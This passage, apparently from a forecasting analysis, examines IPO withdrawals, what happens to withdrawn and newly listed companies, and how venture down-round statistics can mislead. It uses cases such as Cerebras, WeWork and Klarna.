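- ANH Structure, an aerospace parts maker, had lost money for three years in a row. It forecast a profit in 2028, when half of its sales were supposed to come from a single aircraft project.

Most of these weaknesses predate November, so they cannot by themselves explain why six companies withdrew within 16 days. The falling market better explains the timing, though the weaknesses may explain why these companies were vulnerable. Checking whether the weaknesses made them vulnerable would require the same details about the three companies that did not withdraw.

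If each of the nine companies had independently faced a 20% risk of withdrawing, the probability of six or more withdrawals would have been about 0.3%, or one such month in 27 years. Clusters are much more common than that because withdrawals are not independent, so six during one market fall should count as closer to one piece of evidence than six.

### Problems at the company, and better offers

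Companies most often blame market conditions when they withdraw a listing. Renaissance Capital's short guide *Withdrawal* casts doubt on that explanation and gives insufficient demand for the particular deal as the most common reason. It also lists a bad quarter, private funding and a takeover. Blaming the market is convenient for managers who hope to try again, since it implies that nothing is wrong with the company.

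Helbing and colleagues also conclude that withdrawals in Europe depend mainly on features of the company and its offer. Negative news before the IPO raised the probability of withdrawal by as much as 14 percentage points, and a plan to spend the proceeds on repaying debt raised it by up to 3 percentage points. Companies were also more likely to withdraw if their chief executive chaired the board. They were less likely to withdraw if they described their intellectual capital in the prospectus or if insiders agreed to hold their shares for longer. Some of the link between bad news and withdrawal may exist because journalists write more critically about a listing that is already in trouble.

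This conclusion is compatible with Bernstein's, because differences between companies help explain which ones withdraw, and market falls help explain when. The European withdrawal rate rose from 3.5% in 2003 to 22% in 2011, and corporate governance is unlikely to have worsened enough in eight years to account for that rise.

A withdrawal can also be good news for the owners. Some companies prepare an IPO while looking for a buyer, which is known as a dual track. If a buyer offers more than the stock market is likely to pay, the company sells itself and cancels the listing. Outsiders usually learn of the search for a buyer only when the sale is announced. According to *A success dressed as a failure?*, most of the 334 European companies that withdrew later took part in a merger or acquisition. But not all of them had a better offer when they withdrew.

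*Venture Capital & the Decline of IPOs* tries to separate withdrawals made to accept a takeover bid from failures. In its model, a company that has filed can complete the IPO, wait, or withdraw and sell itself. Some companies suffer a sudden setback that forces them to withdraw and sell at a poor price, and this risk is the same with or without venture capital. Others receive a takeover bid and accept it if it is worth more than carrying on. Founders tend to hold out for the IPO because they value running a listed company, which the model puts at 27% of the company's value. Venture investors get no such benefit, so they accept more bids. They gain control when the company's value drops below a level set in their contract.

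The model was built to explain why venture-backed companies more often did well after withdrawing an IPO. They withdrew about as often as other companies, but 28% of their withdrawals ended in a sale that beat the return on public markets after adjusting for risk, compared with 12.5% for the others. Among companies that completed their IPOs, the two groups did equally well, which suggests that the difference comes from the decision to withdraw.

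The evidence for this explanation is weak. The percentages are based on only 15 of 54 venture-backed withdrawals and 5 of 40 others, and the main causal estimate is statistically significant only at a lenient threshold. Every company in the sample was eventually acquired, so the sample omits companies that stayed independent or went bankrupt without a buyer. Even so, about a fifth of the withdrawals turned out well for investors, so a count that treats every withdrawal as a failure will misclassify cases like these.

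The paper also reports that 23.6% of companies withdrew in cold IPO markets and 8.1% in hot ones. These rates show how withdrawals vary with the state of the market at the time. A forecaster needs to know how often withdrawals come before a turn that has not yet begun, so the almost threefold difference can't be used as the likelihood ratio for a financial turn.

### How confidential filing distorts the rate

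Most filings in the large US samples were made before confidential filing became available in 2012, so companies that filed and then gave up normally left a public record. Today's counts exclude companies that give up while their draft is still confidential.

Suppose 100 companies start the listing process and 20 give up. If all 100 file publicly at the start, the withdrawal rate is 20%. If they instead file confidentially and 12 of the 20 give up before publishing anything, the public sees 88 filings and 8 withdrawals, a rate of 9%. The measured rate is less than half as high, even though the same number of companies failed to list. The 12 is invented, because nobody outside the SEC has the full count of abandoned drafts.

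This bias makes it risky to compare recent rates with older ones. A low withdrawal rate in 2026 might mean that IPOs have become safer, or only that more companies now give up in private. The public count may also rise less in a bad market than it used to, because companies still at the draft stage can wait or leave unnoticed. But a company that withdraws after filing publicly today has often already met investors and decided to go ahead, so its withdrawal may be a stronger sign of a sudden change than a typical withdrawal was in the 1990s.

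The right base rate therefore depends on how far a company has got in the listing process. For one that has published its prospectus, 20% is probably too high, because the weakest candidates have already dropped out. For one that has only submitted a draft, 20% may be too low, because filing privately takes little commitment and attracts companies that are less sure of their plans. It is even harder to choose a rate for companies that announce a confidential filing and then postpone, as OpenAI did this year. Their delays are widely reported, but there is no count of similar companies to compare them with.

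## What happens afterwards to companies that withdraw and to those that list

Most companies that withdraw an IPO never complete one. Researchers who followed them found that 7% to 13% eventually listed, a third or more were acquired, a similar share stayed private, and 11% to 22% failed. Of the companies that do list, about six in ten trade below their first-day closing price three years later.

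### Where withdrawn companies end up

*Sell Or Die*, by Helbing, Lucey and Vigne, traces all 334 withdrawals in its European sample through company registers, news archives and financial databases. It counts a company as sold if a buyer took a majority stake, and as inactive if it had gone bankrupt or stopped operating. It compares its results with those of Boeh and Dunbar's working paper *Post IPO Withdrawal Outcomes* (2013), which followed 588 US companies that withdrew between 1999 and 2004.

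| Outcome | US | Europe, all | Europe, venture capital | Europe, private equity | Europe, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed later | 13% | 7% | 14% | 13% | 5% |
| Sold or merged | 42% | 33% | 43% | 50% | 25% |
| Stayed private | 36% | 37% | 29% | 21% | 44% |
| Inactive | 11% | 22% | 14% | 15% | 27% |
| Number of companies | 588 | 334 | 35 | 84 | 215 |

The US figures add up to 102%, possibly because some companies fall into two groups. BioSpace (2019), a biotechnology news site, gives the same percentages but describes the 36% as companies that raised private capital again and the 11% as companies that filed for bankruptcy. Under that description, a company that raised money privately and later found a buyer could be counted twice. The US failure rate would also leave out companies that closed without filing for bankruptcy, so it wouldn't be directly comparable with the European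 one.

Without the 92 companies from London's junior market, the European failure rate drops from 22% to about 16%. Companies that filed in hot markets were more likely to end up inactive, perhaps because weaker companies try to list when investors are keen.

*A success dressed as a failure?*, the journal version of the same study, reports in its abstract that most of the companies merged or were sold, while the working paper puts the share at one in three. Some companies may have found buyers between the two versions, but one in three is the safer figure.

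Most successful venture-backed companies are eventually sold, whether or not they ever file for an IPO. Huang, Ritter and Zhang report in *Going Public with IPOs and SPAC Mergers* that only about 10% of successful exits by venture investors over the past twenty years were IPOs. Many of the companies that withdrew and then found a buyer would probably have been sold anyway.

Helbing and colleagues classify a sale or a later listing as a positive outcome and the other two outcomes as negative, which makes 41% positive and 59% negative. This classification is crude, because a company can do well while private and owners can sell at a very low price. *Venture Capital & the Decline of IPOs* measures what investors earned, on a scale where zero means they did as well as in public markets after adjusting for risk. The average withdrawal scored −0.24 with venture backing and −0.46 without it, even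 though every company in that sample eventually found a buyer. The advantage of venture backing was largest among small companies and reversed among large ones, but these subgroups are tiny because the sample has only 94 withdrawals.

In her review of the research, Helbing reports that companies gained from choosing a sale over an IPO only if the buyer acquired them before they formally withdrew the IPO.

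### How long it takes

Withdrawn companies that find a buyer tend to do so quickly. Helbing and colleagues estimate that about 25% find one within two years of filing for the IPO, and only 38% within eight. Failures come at a steadier pace, with about 10% of companies failing in the first four years. Successful second attempts to list come either early or very late, with about 5% of companies listing within two years and the total reaching 10% only after ten.

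These percentages can't be added together, because Helbing and colleagues estimate each outcome separately. They drop a company from the failure estimate once it finds a buyer, so that estimate describes companies that are still private. It reaches 50% after about 13 years, although only 22% of the whole sample failed.

Few companies that withdraw a listing try again later. Helbing and colleagues therefore doubt the usual excuse of bad market conditions. They argue that if the market were the obstacle, many more companies would come back once it recovered. But a company may have found other money by then, or may expect investors to hold the first attempt against it. Bernstein's evidence that market falls stop listings is also stronger than an inference from what companies did years later.

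### Why some companies return

Dunbar and Foerster found that venture backing and the lead bank's reputation were the key predictors of whether a company that withdrew would return to the market successfully. Their explanation starts from the "lemon" problem, which the economist George Akerlof described using the market for used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad offer an average price, so owners of good cars keep them and the cars left on sale are worse on average. Investors have extra reason to suspect a company that has withdrawn, because they know an earlier sale failed but not exactly why.

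A leading bank or venture fund can ease that suspicion. Both expect to sell shares in other companies to the same investors, so promoting a bad one would lose them future business. Economists call this certification. Some companies change banks before they try to list again, because the first bank performed poorly or because they can now attract one with a larger share of listings in their industry.

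A less flattering explanation for the effect of venture backing is that venture funds have to return money to their own investors within a set period, so they keep looking for a buyer or a second IPO. Helbing and colleagues favour this explanation for Europe, where they found that venture and private equity backing predicted a return to the IPO market but the bank's prestige did not. If backing worked by certifying a company's quality, the bank's prestige should have mattered too. The European evidence is thin, however, because only five of the 35 venture-backed companies returned.

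A company's chance of returning to the market also affects its decision to withdraw. Suppose investors offer Larkmoor $18 a share and its owners want $20. Larkmoor can withdraw and expect another chance if a well-known venture fund backs it, but otherwise it may do better to take the $18. Dunbar and Foerster argue that companies that are unlikely to return cut their price to complete the listing. A withdrawal by a well-backed company is therefore weaker evidence of trouble than it looks, and some of the most troubled companies never appear in the withdrawal figures.

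### The discount on a second attempt

Investors place a lower value on companies that return to list after withdrawing. Lian and Wang (2009), in *Does the Market Incorporate Previous IPO Withdrawals When Pricing Second‐Time IPOs?*, matched these companies with similar ones that listed at around the same time on their first attempt. Matching by date matters because a company that withdrew in a slump and returned in a boom could get a higher price the second time even if investors were marking it down for having withdrawn.

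Companies that withdrew and later returned sold at significantly lower valuations than the companies they were matched with. Changing banks reduced the discount but did not remove it. The true discount may be larger, since the companies that would have faced the biggest discounts probably never returned.

Afterwards, the returning companies' shares performed about as well as those of their matches. If investors had marked the returning companies down too far, their shares should have done better, so Lian and Wang conclude that the lower price correctly reflected the bad news. But the two groups' business results were also similar, and buying the same results at a lower price should bring a higher return unless the cheaper company is riskier. Lian and Wang think investors did see the returning companies as riskier. There may also have been too few returning companies to detect a modest difference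 in performance.

### Cerebras and WeWork

The AI chipmaker Cerebras published its prospectus on September 30, 2024. AccessIPOs' *Cerebras Stock IPO* estimated that the company would raise $750 million to $1 billion at a valuation of $7 billion to $8 billion. Within days, a US government review of foreign investment in Cerebras put the listing in doubt. The investor was G42, an Abu Dhabi group that also supplied most of Cerebras's revenue.

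Garfinkle (2026) recounts in *Cerebras soars almost 70% by market close in a true blockbuster IPO* that Cerebras withdrew a year later, in October 2025. It was not short of money, having raised $1.1 billion privately days earlier at a valuation of $8.1 billion. In February 2026 it raised another $1 billion at a valuation of about $23 billion.

Cerebras listed on May 14, 2026, about seven months after withdrawing. It sold shares at $185, above an already raised price range, and took in $5.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year's Biggest IPO* (2026). The shares closed that day at $311.07, giving the company a market value of $67 billion. Pipeline Road's *Cerebras Systems Begins Trading on Nasdaq* (2026) puts the value at $86 billion, probably because it includes shares that employees and others have a right to acquire. Bloomberg's figure implies that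 even at the offer price, the company was worth about $40 billion, five times its valuation just before the withdrawal.

That rise doesn't show that Cerebras escaped the second-attempt discount. Demand for AI chips had grown enormously in the meantime, and a similar company listing on its first attempt might have sold its shares for more.

WeWork, which rented out shared offices, was valued at $47 billion in January 2019, when its main backer, the Japanese group SoftBank, invested. Its IPO prospectus, published that August, showed a loss of $1.9 billion on revenue of $1.8 billion in 2018. Investors also objected to founder Adam Neumann's control over the company. The banks discussed valuations below $20 billion, Neumann stepped down as chief executive, and WeWork withdrew the IPO on September 30.

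WeWork had been counting on the IPO to raise at least $3 billion and give it access to $6 billion in loans. Without that money it soon ran short of cash, and SoftBank rescued it in October 2019 at a valuation of about $8 billion. WeWork went public in October 2021 by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a listed shell that raises cash to combine with a private business. The deal valued WeWork at about $9 billion including debt. It filed for bankruptcy in November 2023 and emerged the next year as a private company.

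WeWork's return would have counted as a success in 2022 but as a failure by the end of 2023, so a researcher's conclusion depends on when they stop following the company. The failure was fairly typical of companies that listed by merging with SPACs. Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings: Updated Long-run Statistics* (2025) shows that companies that did so in 2021 had lost an average of 73% by the end of 2023.

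The most useful difference between the two companies, already visible when they withdrew, was that Cerebras had just raised private money while WeWork needed the proceeds of its IPO. When a listing is cancelled or postponed, it therefore helps forecasters to check how long the company can last without it.

The withdrawals by WeWork and Cerebras did not signal a financial turn. The Nasdaq Composite rose about 40% in the twelve months after WeWork withdrew, despite the pandemic crash during that period. A year after Cerebras withdrew, the chip index was within 10% of its record.

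### Research after a withdrawal

A company that fails to list may still do good research. In the test based on market falls, Bernstein found that listing cut the novelty of a company's inventions by about 50%, measured by how often later patents cited the company's patents compared with others from the same year and field. Listing did not change the number of patents.

Skilled inventors were more likely to leave after a listing, and those who stayed produced less novel work. Listed companies partly offset this by hiring new inventors and buying other companies. Acquired patents made up more than a fifth of their portfolios over the next five years. The drop in novelty was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board, which suggests that shareholder pressure pushes less secure managers towards safer projects.

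The companies in Bernstein's study filed to go public between 1985 and 2003, and few needed as much outside capital as frontier AI companies do. For an AI laboratory, losing the proceeds of an IPO could matter more than keeping its inventors. Still, a withdrawn listing is not in itself a reason to expect slower technical progress.

### How companies perform after they list

Newly listed companies usually do worse than the market. Ritter calculates what an investor would have earned by buying at the first day's closing price and holding for three years, or until the shares left the exchange. The last column below subtracts the return on the US market over the same period.

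| US companies listed | Number | Average three-year return | Difference from the market, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1980–2023 | 9,181 | 19.4% | −20.2 |
| Technology, 1980–2023 | 3,320 | 21.8% | −12.6 |
| Technology, excluding 1999–2000 | 2,689 | 42.3% | −5.1 |
| Technology with sales above $100 million, excluding 1999–2000 | 963 | 53.1% | +13.7 |
| Unprofitable technology with sales above $100 million, excluding 1999–2000 | 417 | 41.2% | +11.1 |
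| All, 1999–2000 only | 856 | −53.1% | −31.8 |

The overall shortfall is about 5.4% a year. For technology companies, much of it seems to come from the kind of company rather than from being newly listed, since newly listed technology companies trailed established companies of similar size and valuation by only 0.2 points.

The 417 unprofitable technology companies with substantial sales are the closest match for a large AI laboratory, and they beat the market. But the group excludes companies that listed in 1999 and 2000, just before or during a financial turn. Anyone asking whether a turn is coming needs to consider those companies, even though they can be ignored when forecasting performance in ordinary times.

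The typical listing also does worse than the average. In a slightly different sample of 8,883 IPOs from 1975 to 2020, 59% were at or below their first-day closing price after three years, and 60% were after five. After three years, 37.5% had lost more than half their value. Companies with sales of at least $100 million did better, but 47% were still at or below that price after three years. A few huge winners pull up the average. Yahoo, for example, listed in 1996 and rose 154% on its first day, then almost 3,600% over the next three years.

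The largest technology listings have done poorly at first. *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company* (Phillips, 2026) looks at the six biggest since 2012: Facebook, Alibaba, Uber, Snowflake, Rivian and Arm. Six months after listing, all but Arm were below their first-day close and behind the S&P 500. An investment of $10,000 in each at that close would have been worth $53,654, compared with $64,110 in the index, and would have caught up only after three years. SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, was also below its first-day close that November.

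### What a price below the first close tells a forecaster

A fall below the first-day close is weak evidence of a financial turn because it is very common without one. Even if every newly listed company fell below its first-day close before a turn, seeing one do so would multiply the odds of a turn by at most 1 divided by the share of companies that fall at other times. That limit is about 1.7 if the share is 59%, about 2.1 with the 47% for companies with larger sales, and 1.2 with the five out of six for the giants.

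These limits are slightly too low because the rates include companies that listed shortly before a turn, but some companies hold up even before a turn, which lowers the ratio. Six giants are far too few to give a precise rate. A likelihood ratio between 1 and 1.5 is reasonable for a single large technology company.

The first close is also a demanding benchmark. If Larkmoor sells shares at $25, closes its first day at $30 and later trades at $27, it is 10% below its first close but 8% above its offering price. The price at six months is especially hard to interpret, because founders and early investors can usually sell by then, and the extra supply can lower the price without any change in the sector.

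Of the five giants that were down after six months, Facebook, Alibaba and Uber were false alarms under the combined test. Rivian reached its six-month mark in May 2022, when the downturn was already under way. Snowflake reached that mark in March 2021, about eight months before the Nasdaq Composite peaked, so only Snowflake could be read as an early warning.

A much larger fall in share price is not necessarily better evidence of a financial turn. Three of the six giants lost more than half their value within a year. Facebook's shares fell from $38.23 at the close of their first day to $17.73 in September 2012, but the Nasdaq Composite rose 38% the following year.

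## How common down rounds are and what the figures miss

A company's headline valuation can rise in a down round, as Larkmoor's did. Suppose a company has 10 million shares, and investors in its last round paid $10 a share, for a post-money valuation of $100 million. It now raises $40 million at a pre-money valuation of $80 million. The new investors pay $8 a share and receive 5 million shares. The post-money valuation is therefore 15 million × $8, or $120 million. A report that the valuation rose by 20% would be accurate, even though each existing share lost 20% of its value. This happens whenever the new money ($40 million here) exceeds the total loss on the existing shares ($20 million).

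The new pre-money valuation should be compared with the old post-money valuation, because both cover the same shares. Comparing two pre-money valuations can also mislead. If a company raises $30 million at a pre-money valuation of $70 million, its post-money valuation is $100 million. If it then raises money at a pre-money valuation of $80 million, its share price has fallen by 20%, but its pre-money valuation has risen by 14%. The mid-2026 edition of the *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly report by a data firm and the US venture capital trade association, compares pre-money valuations when it reports that Anthropic's valuation rose by 157% in three months, from $350 billion to $900 billion. The earlier round had left Anthropic with a post-money valuation of $380 billion, so its share price rose by about 137%. The difference hardly matters when a price more than doubles,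 but it could make a small fall look like a rise.

Even the fair comparison can miss a price cut if the company creates extra shares for its staff before the round. If the company in the example added 1 million such shares and then raised money at a pre-money valuation of $100 million, the round would look flat. But the share price would be $100 million ÷ 11 million, or $9.09, which is 9% lower.

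### Down-round rates

The law firm Fenwick & West has the longest record of down rounds, having published a quarterly report since 2002, according to its *Venture Beacon* (2026). Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026) covers companies that track their shareholders with Carta's software. PitchBook's *2025 Annual US VC Valuations and Returns Report* (2026) covers the US market more broadly, and Garfinkle's *Startup down rounds are at a 10 year high* (2025) gives PitchBook's figure for the first part of 2025.

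Two other law firms report on deals they worked on. Cooley's *Record $85.7 Billion Invested; Up Rounds Remain Strong* (2026) and *Q3 2026 Venture Financing Report* include every stage, while the down-round figures in Wilson Sonsini's *The Entrepreneurs Report* (2026) start at Series B.

| Source | Rounds covered | Period | Share that were down rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenwick's early surveys | Silicon Valley | 2002 | more than half |
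| Fenwick's early surveys | Silicon Valley | Q1 2009 | 46% |
| Carta | Its US customers | 2023, at the peak | 22% |
| PitchBook | US | 2024 | about 15% |
| Garfinkle, from PitchBook | US | 2025, to August | 15.9% |
| PitchBook | US | 2025, full year | 14.3% |
| Carta | Its US customers | Q1 2026 | 11.4% |
| Cooley | Its own deals | Q1 2026 | 10.9% |
| Cooley | Its own deals | Q2 2026 | 12.0% |
| Wilson Sonsini | Its own deals, Series B and later | Q2 2026 | about 3% |
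| Cooley | Its own deals | Q3 2026 | 7.7% |

Outside the busts, most of these rates lie between 8% and 16%. Carta's peak in 2023 was about twice its latest rate, and Fenwick's rates in the two older busts were more than twice Carta's peak. Down rounds become more common in a bust, but the increase may come too late to give a warning.

An ordinary down-round rate can easily sound alarming. In an August 2025 headline, Garfinkle reported a rate of 15.9%, the highest in a decade, but the rate for the whole year was 14.3%, about a point lower than in 2024. No financial turn followed in the next twelve months, and US venture investment set a record.

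### Why the sources disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because sources count different rounds in the total. A company's first round cannot be a down round because there is no earlier price. Cooley handled 162 financings in the third quarter of 2026, but its percentages (87.5% up, 4.8% flat and 7.7% down) fit a total of 104 rounds, 8 of them down. The other 58 were probably mostly first rounds. Dividing those 8 by all 162 would give 4.9%. A similar difference may explain why Stout (2025), a valuation adviser using PitchBook's data, put down rounds at only 10.9% of total deals in the third quarter of 2025.

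Each source also covers different companies. A law firm's data covers its clients, and Carta's covers the startups that pay for its software. PitchBook can classify a round only if it knows the price of that round and of the previous one. Wilson Sonsini's 3% looks especially low, since weak companies should find it hardest to hold their price in later rounds. The *2025 Venture Capital Report* from Gunderson Dettmer, another large startup law firm, found the highest share of down rounds at Series C. Wilson Sonsini's later-stage clients may have been stronger than average.

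Fenwick has also changed its data source. Its *Q3 2025 Venture Beacon* used figures from Aumni, a data company owned by J.P. Morgan, but the 2026 edition uses Carta's. A jump between the two years could reflect the change of source. Fenwick's latest figures are also no longer an independent check on Carta's.

Sources differ on whether rates are back to normal. Carta says its 11.4% is in line with 2019 and 2020. PitchBook's *Q1 2026 US VC Valuations and Returns Report* (2026) reports that the share of down and flat rounds in the same quarter was still higher than before the pandemic. Both could be true, because PitchBook's measure includes flat rounds. By the middle of the year, down and flat rounds made up 13.1% of deals, the lowest share since 2022, according to The Next Web's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars* (2026).

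Cooley's down-round rate improved further in the latest quarter, falling from 12.0% to 7.7%, but the change is hard to interpret because the counts are small, about 14 down rounds and then 8. Four more down rounds would have made the latest rate 11.5%. Random variation alone would produce a change at least this large more than a quarter of the time.

For these reasons, a forecaster should follow one source and compare it only with its own past figures. Carta's figures show the rate of down rounds roughly halving from 22% in 2023, but comparing that 22% with Wilson Sonsini's 3% for 2026 would suggest a sevenfold drop.

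### AI companies' share of down rounds

PitchBook found that AI companies accounted for 29.3% of down rounds in the first part of 2025, Garfinkle reports. They accounted for 40% of all US venture deals that year, according to PitchBook, so they had fewer down rounds than their share of deals would predict. Without that comparison, the down-round figure may suggest that investors were losing faith in AI.

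If AI companies had 29.3% of the down rounds and 40% of the deals, their down-round rate was roughly 12% (29.3 ÷ 40 × the overall rate of 15.9%). The same calculation gives about 19% for other companies.

The true gap may be smaller, because the 40% includes first rounds, which made up well over half of US deals in the first half of 2026. If AI companies are younger than average, they have a smaller share of the later rounds, in which a price can fall. If that share were 33%, the down-round rate would be 14% for AI companies and 17% for others. The share would have to be below 29.3% for AI companies to have the higher rate, which seems unlikely. In Gunderson Dettmer's deals, AI companies made up at least 48% of the rounds at every stage, though its clients may include more AI companies than the market as a whole.

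Down rounds can be numerous even when they are a small share of deals. NVCA (2026) estimates that US companies completed 5,012 venture deals in the third quarter of 2026. If about 40% of those were repeat rounds and one in ten repeat rounds was a down round, there were about 200 down rounds in three months. If AI companies accounted for the same share of down rounds as in 2025, they had about 60, or 20 a month. A forecaster therefore learns almost nothing from one more down round at an AI company unless the company is unusually important.

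### Companies that raise nothing

A company whose value has fallen can often avoid a down round by not raising money. It can cut costs and live on its cash while keeping its last valuation. By the end of 2025, 41% of US unicorns (private companies valued at $1 billion or more) had not raised since at least 2022, according to the year-end *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). None of them could appear in the down-round counts for 2023, 2024 or 2025.

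Outsiders see a young company's value only occasionally, such as when it raises money, and more often when the company is doing well. Successful companies are therefore overrepresented in any average of observed valuations. Korteweg and Sorensen (2010) studied this problem in *Risk and Return Characteristics of Venture Capital-Backed Entrepreneurial Companies*.

Suppose ten companies are each valued at $100 million. Five then double in value and five halve. Four of the companies that doubled raise money, but only one of those that halved does. The five that raised money gained 70% on average, while all ten gained 25%. The down-round rate is 20%, although half of the ten companies lost value.

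Korteweg and Sorensen correct for this with a model in two parts. In the first, a company's value changes every month with the stock market and with chance events specific to the company, whether or not anyone observes it. In the second, the chance of seeing a valuation in a given month depends on the company's current value and on factors such as how long ago it last raised money. Estimating both parts together makes a long gap between valuations informative, because a company that has not raised money for years has probably done badly. The correction sharply lowered the estimated market-adjusted returns on venture-backed companies and raised their estimated risk.

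The same bias can make the down-round rate fall when the market gets worse. If investors become more cautious and the one weak company that raised money in the example no longer can, the rate drops from 20% to zero. When investors relax, weak companies return and accept lower prices, which raises the rate. A low rate is therefore reassuring only if the number of companies raising money is holding up, but Carta's *State of Private Markets* for 2025 counts 4,859 rounds, the fewest in at least six years, even as the down-round rate fell below 14% in the final quarter.

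Estimates suggest that many companies that have not raised a new round are worth much less than they were at their last one. PitchBook calculated that more than a quarter of unicorns had fallen below $1 billion since their last round, compared with a down-round rate of 14.3%. It put the average discount at 68% for startups that last raised in 2021, 52% for 2022 and 19% for 2023. These figures depend partly on a valuation model that PitchBook sells, but trading on Forge, a marketplace for private shares, gives similar results. The Next Web reports that in mid-2026 the median discount on Forge was 59% for companies that last raised in 2021, 54% for 2022 and less than 5% for 2025.

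The Next Web concludes that two businesses with the same revenue can sell for different prices only because of when they last raised money. That is probably too strong. Companies that grew well after 2021 have mostly raised again and moved to a later group, so those still in the 2021 group are weaker on average. Buyers also have little information about them. Both factors could help explain the discounts, but the data do not show how much each contributes.

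Some frontier AI companies raise money every few months, so their prices are recent, and a real fall in their value would show up in a new round sooner than at most other companies.

### Bridge rounds

A company that needs money but does not want to set a new share price can raise a bridge round. Many bridge rounds use convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares at the next full round, often at a discount to the price new investors pay. The notes set no share price, so these rounds cannot be down rounds. If the share price falls at the next full round, the down round appears in the statistics a year or more after the company ran short of money.

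Wilson Sonsini found that companies past the seed stage raised a median of $3 million through such notes in the first quarter of 2026 and $2 million in the second. Almost half of the notes had more than a year to run. The amounts are too small to matter to a frontier AI laboratory, but the notes could delay bad news from many smaller companies.

Bridge rounds can also make the statistics harder to interpret because the definition varies. Fenwick and Carta count any round after the first in the same series as a bridge, so a healthy company that sells a second batch of Series B shares six months after the first has raised a bridge round. Carta reports that late-stage bridge funding became more common in 2025, when few companies could list. The increase could mean that companies were in trouble, or only that they were waiting longer to go public.

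### Terms that hold up the price

A company can also keep its share price up by giving new investors better terms. Suppose the company in the first example refuses to sell below $10 a share, and a new investor buys 4 million shares at that price for $40 million, or 28.6% of the company. This counts as a flat round with a post-money valuation of $140 million.

In return, the investor may ask for a stronger liquidation preference, the right to be paid before other shareholders when the company is sold. The usual preference returns the investor's money once. If the investor put in $40 million and a buyer later pays $80 million for the company, the investor takes $40 million and the other shareholders split the rest. With a preference of twice the investment, the investor takes the full $80 million and the others get nothing. The price is $10 a share in both deals, but the ordinary shares are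 worth less in the second.

*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) measured the effect of such terms at 135 US unicorns. A headline valuation treats every share as if it were worth as much as the newest one. The paper instead used the companies' legal filings to value each class of shares separately, according to what its owners would receive in different outcomes. Headline valuations were on average 48% above the paper's estimates of fair value, and 14 were more than double. By these estimates, 65 of the companies were worth less than $1 billion.

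In 2014, for example, the payments company Square sold shares at $15.46 and promised the buyers at least $18.56 a share in an IPO. It listed a year later at $9 and had to give those investors extra shares worth about $93 million, which reduced other shareholders' stakes.

If terms stay the same from one round to the next, both valuations are too high by a similar proportion, and the change between them is still roughly right. The 48% overvaluation therefore doesn't mean that prices have secretly fallen. A forecaster should worry when terms become tougher while prices hold steady. Most investor protections disappear when a company lists successfully, because investors usually swap their special shares for ordinary ones.

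Deal terms were mostly mild in 2026. In Cooley's third-quarter deals, 97.5% of liquidation preferences were limited to the amount invested. Wilson Sonsini found that 16% of financings at Series B and later gave the newest investors the right to be paid before earlier ones, compared with 30% of the unicorns that Gornall and Strebulaev studied. The two samples differ, but neither figure suggests that companies widely use such terms to hide lower prices.

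Pay-to-play provisions, which take some rights away from existing investors who do not put money into a new round, have become more common. Cooley found them in 11.1% of deals in the third quarter of 2026, the highest share since it began publishing the figures in 2014, and suggests that companies may be trying harder to keep existing investors involved. Wilson Sonsini found them in 42% of down rounds in 2025 but only about 2% of up rounds.

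A record share of pay-to-play deals in a quarter with few down rounds could therefore mean that some companies are under more strain than their prices show. But the record share of 11.1% represents only 18 of 162 deals. Cooley also reported 10.1% in both the second and third quarters of 2025, and no turn followed within a year. It has revised these figures too, lowering the rate for the second quarter of 2026 from 8.4% to 7.1%.

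The headline price can also hide differences within a single round. PitchBook and NVCA warn that a post-money valuation usually reflects the highest price in the round, and that some investors pay less. Suppose a company last sold shares at $10, and now raises half of its new money at $8 a share and half at $12. Reporters will use the $12 price and describe an up round, but the new investors paid an average of $9.60 a share. Many of the largest rounds also include money that investors had promised earlier. Anthropic's $65 billion round in the spring of 2026 included $15 billion of such money.

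### Price cuts outside funding rounds

Many companies accept a lower valuation when they go public or are sold, and neither event counts as a funding round. PitchBook found that 14 of the 17 US unicorns that went public in 2025 did so at a lower valuation than they had received privately. Garfinkle's examples include Chime, a financial technology company that listed at $9.1 billion after a peak of $25 billion, and Circle, which issues a digital currency and fell from $7.7 billion to $5.8 billion. In 2026 the bank Capital One bought Brex, which provides company credit cards, for $5.2 billion, down from a peak valuation of $12.3 billion.

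A listing below the last private valuation is therefore normal for companies that raised money at 2021 prices. In an ordinary year, 14 out of 17 unicorns listed this way, so even if every unicorn did so before a financial turn, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.2. Such a listing would be stronger evidence of a turn if an AI company had raised money only months earlier, because an old boom could not explain the lower price.

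### What follows a down round

Founders and staff lose part of their stake in a down round, and they can lose more because earlier investors often have a right to compensation. The usual method lowers the price at which their special shares convert into ordinary ones:

new conversion price = old price × (A + B) ÷ (A + C)

A is the number of shares before the round, B is the number the new investors would have received for their money at the old price, and C is the number the company issues to them. In the first example these are 10 million, 4 million and 5 million, so the conversion price falls from $10 to $9.33. An investor with 3 million shares can then convert them into about 3.2 million. A harsher version, the full ratchet, lowers the conversion price to $8 and gives the same investor 3.75 million. Staff who hold options to buy shares at $10 would pay more than the shares are worth, so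 the company may struggle to keep them.

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, had one of the largest down rounds on record. Investors valued it at $31 billion in March 2021 and $45.6 billion that June. In July 2022 it raised $800 million at a post-money valuation of $6.7 billion. Newspapers reported a fall of 85%, but the pre-money valuation, which excludes the $800 million raised, was $5.9 billion, so the existing shares had lost about 87% of their value.

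Klarna had begun cutting jobs two months before that round, and it reported a quarterly profit in late 2023. It filed publicly for a US listing in March 2025 but postponed it in April, when new American tariffs pushed share prices down. It listed in September 2025 at $40 a share, which valued it at about $15 billion. At that price, investors who bought in 2022 had more than doubled their money, while those who bought in June 2021 had lost about two-thirds of theirs. The April postponement was a false alarm, as the Nasdaq Composite reached new records that summer.

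Other well-known companies had very different results:

| Company | Peak before the down round | Down round | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeWork, shared offices | $47 billion, January 2019 | about $8 billion, October 2019 | Bankruptcy in November 2023 |
| Klarna, consumer credit | $45.6 billion, June 2021 | $6.7 billion, July 2022 | Listing at about $15 billion, September 2025 |
| Stripe, online payments | $95 billion, March 2021 | $50 billion, March 2023 | $159 billion by mid-2026 |
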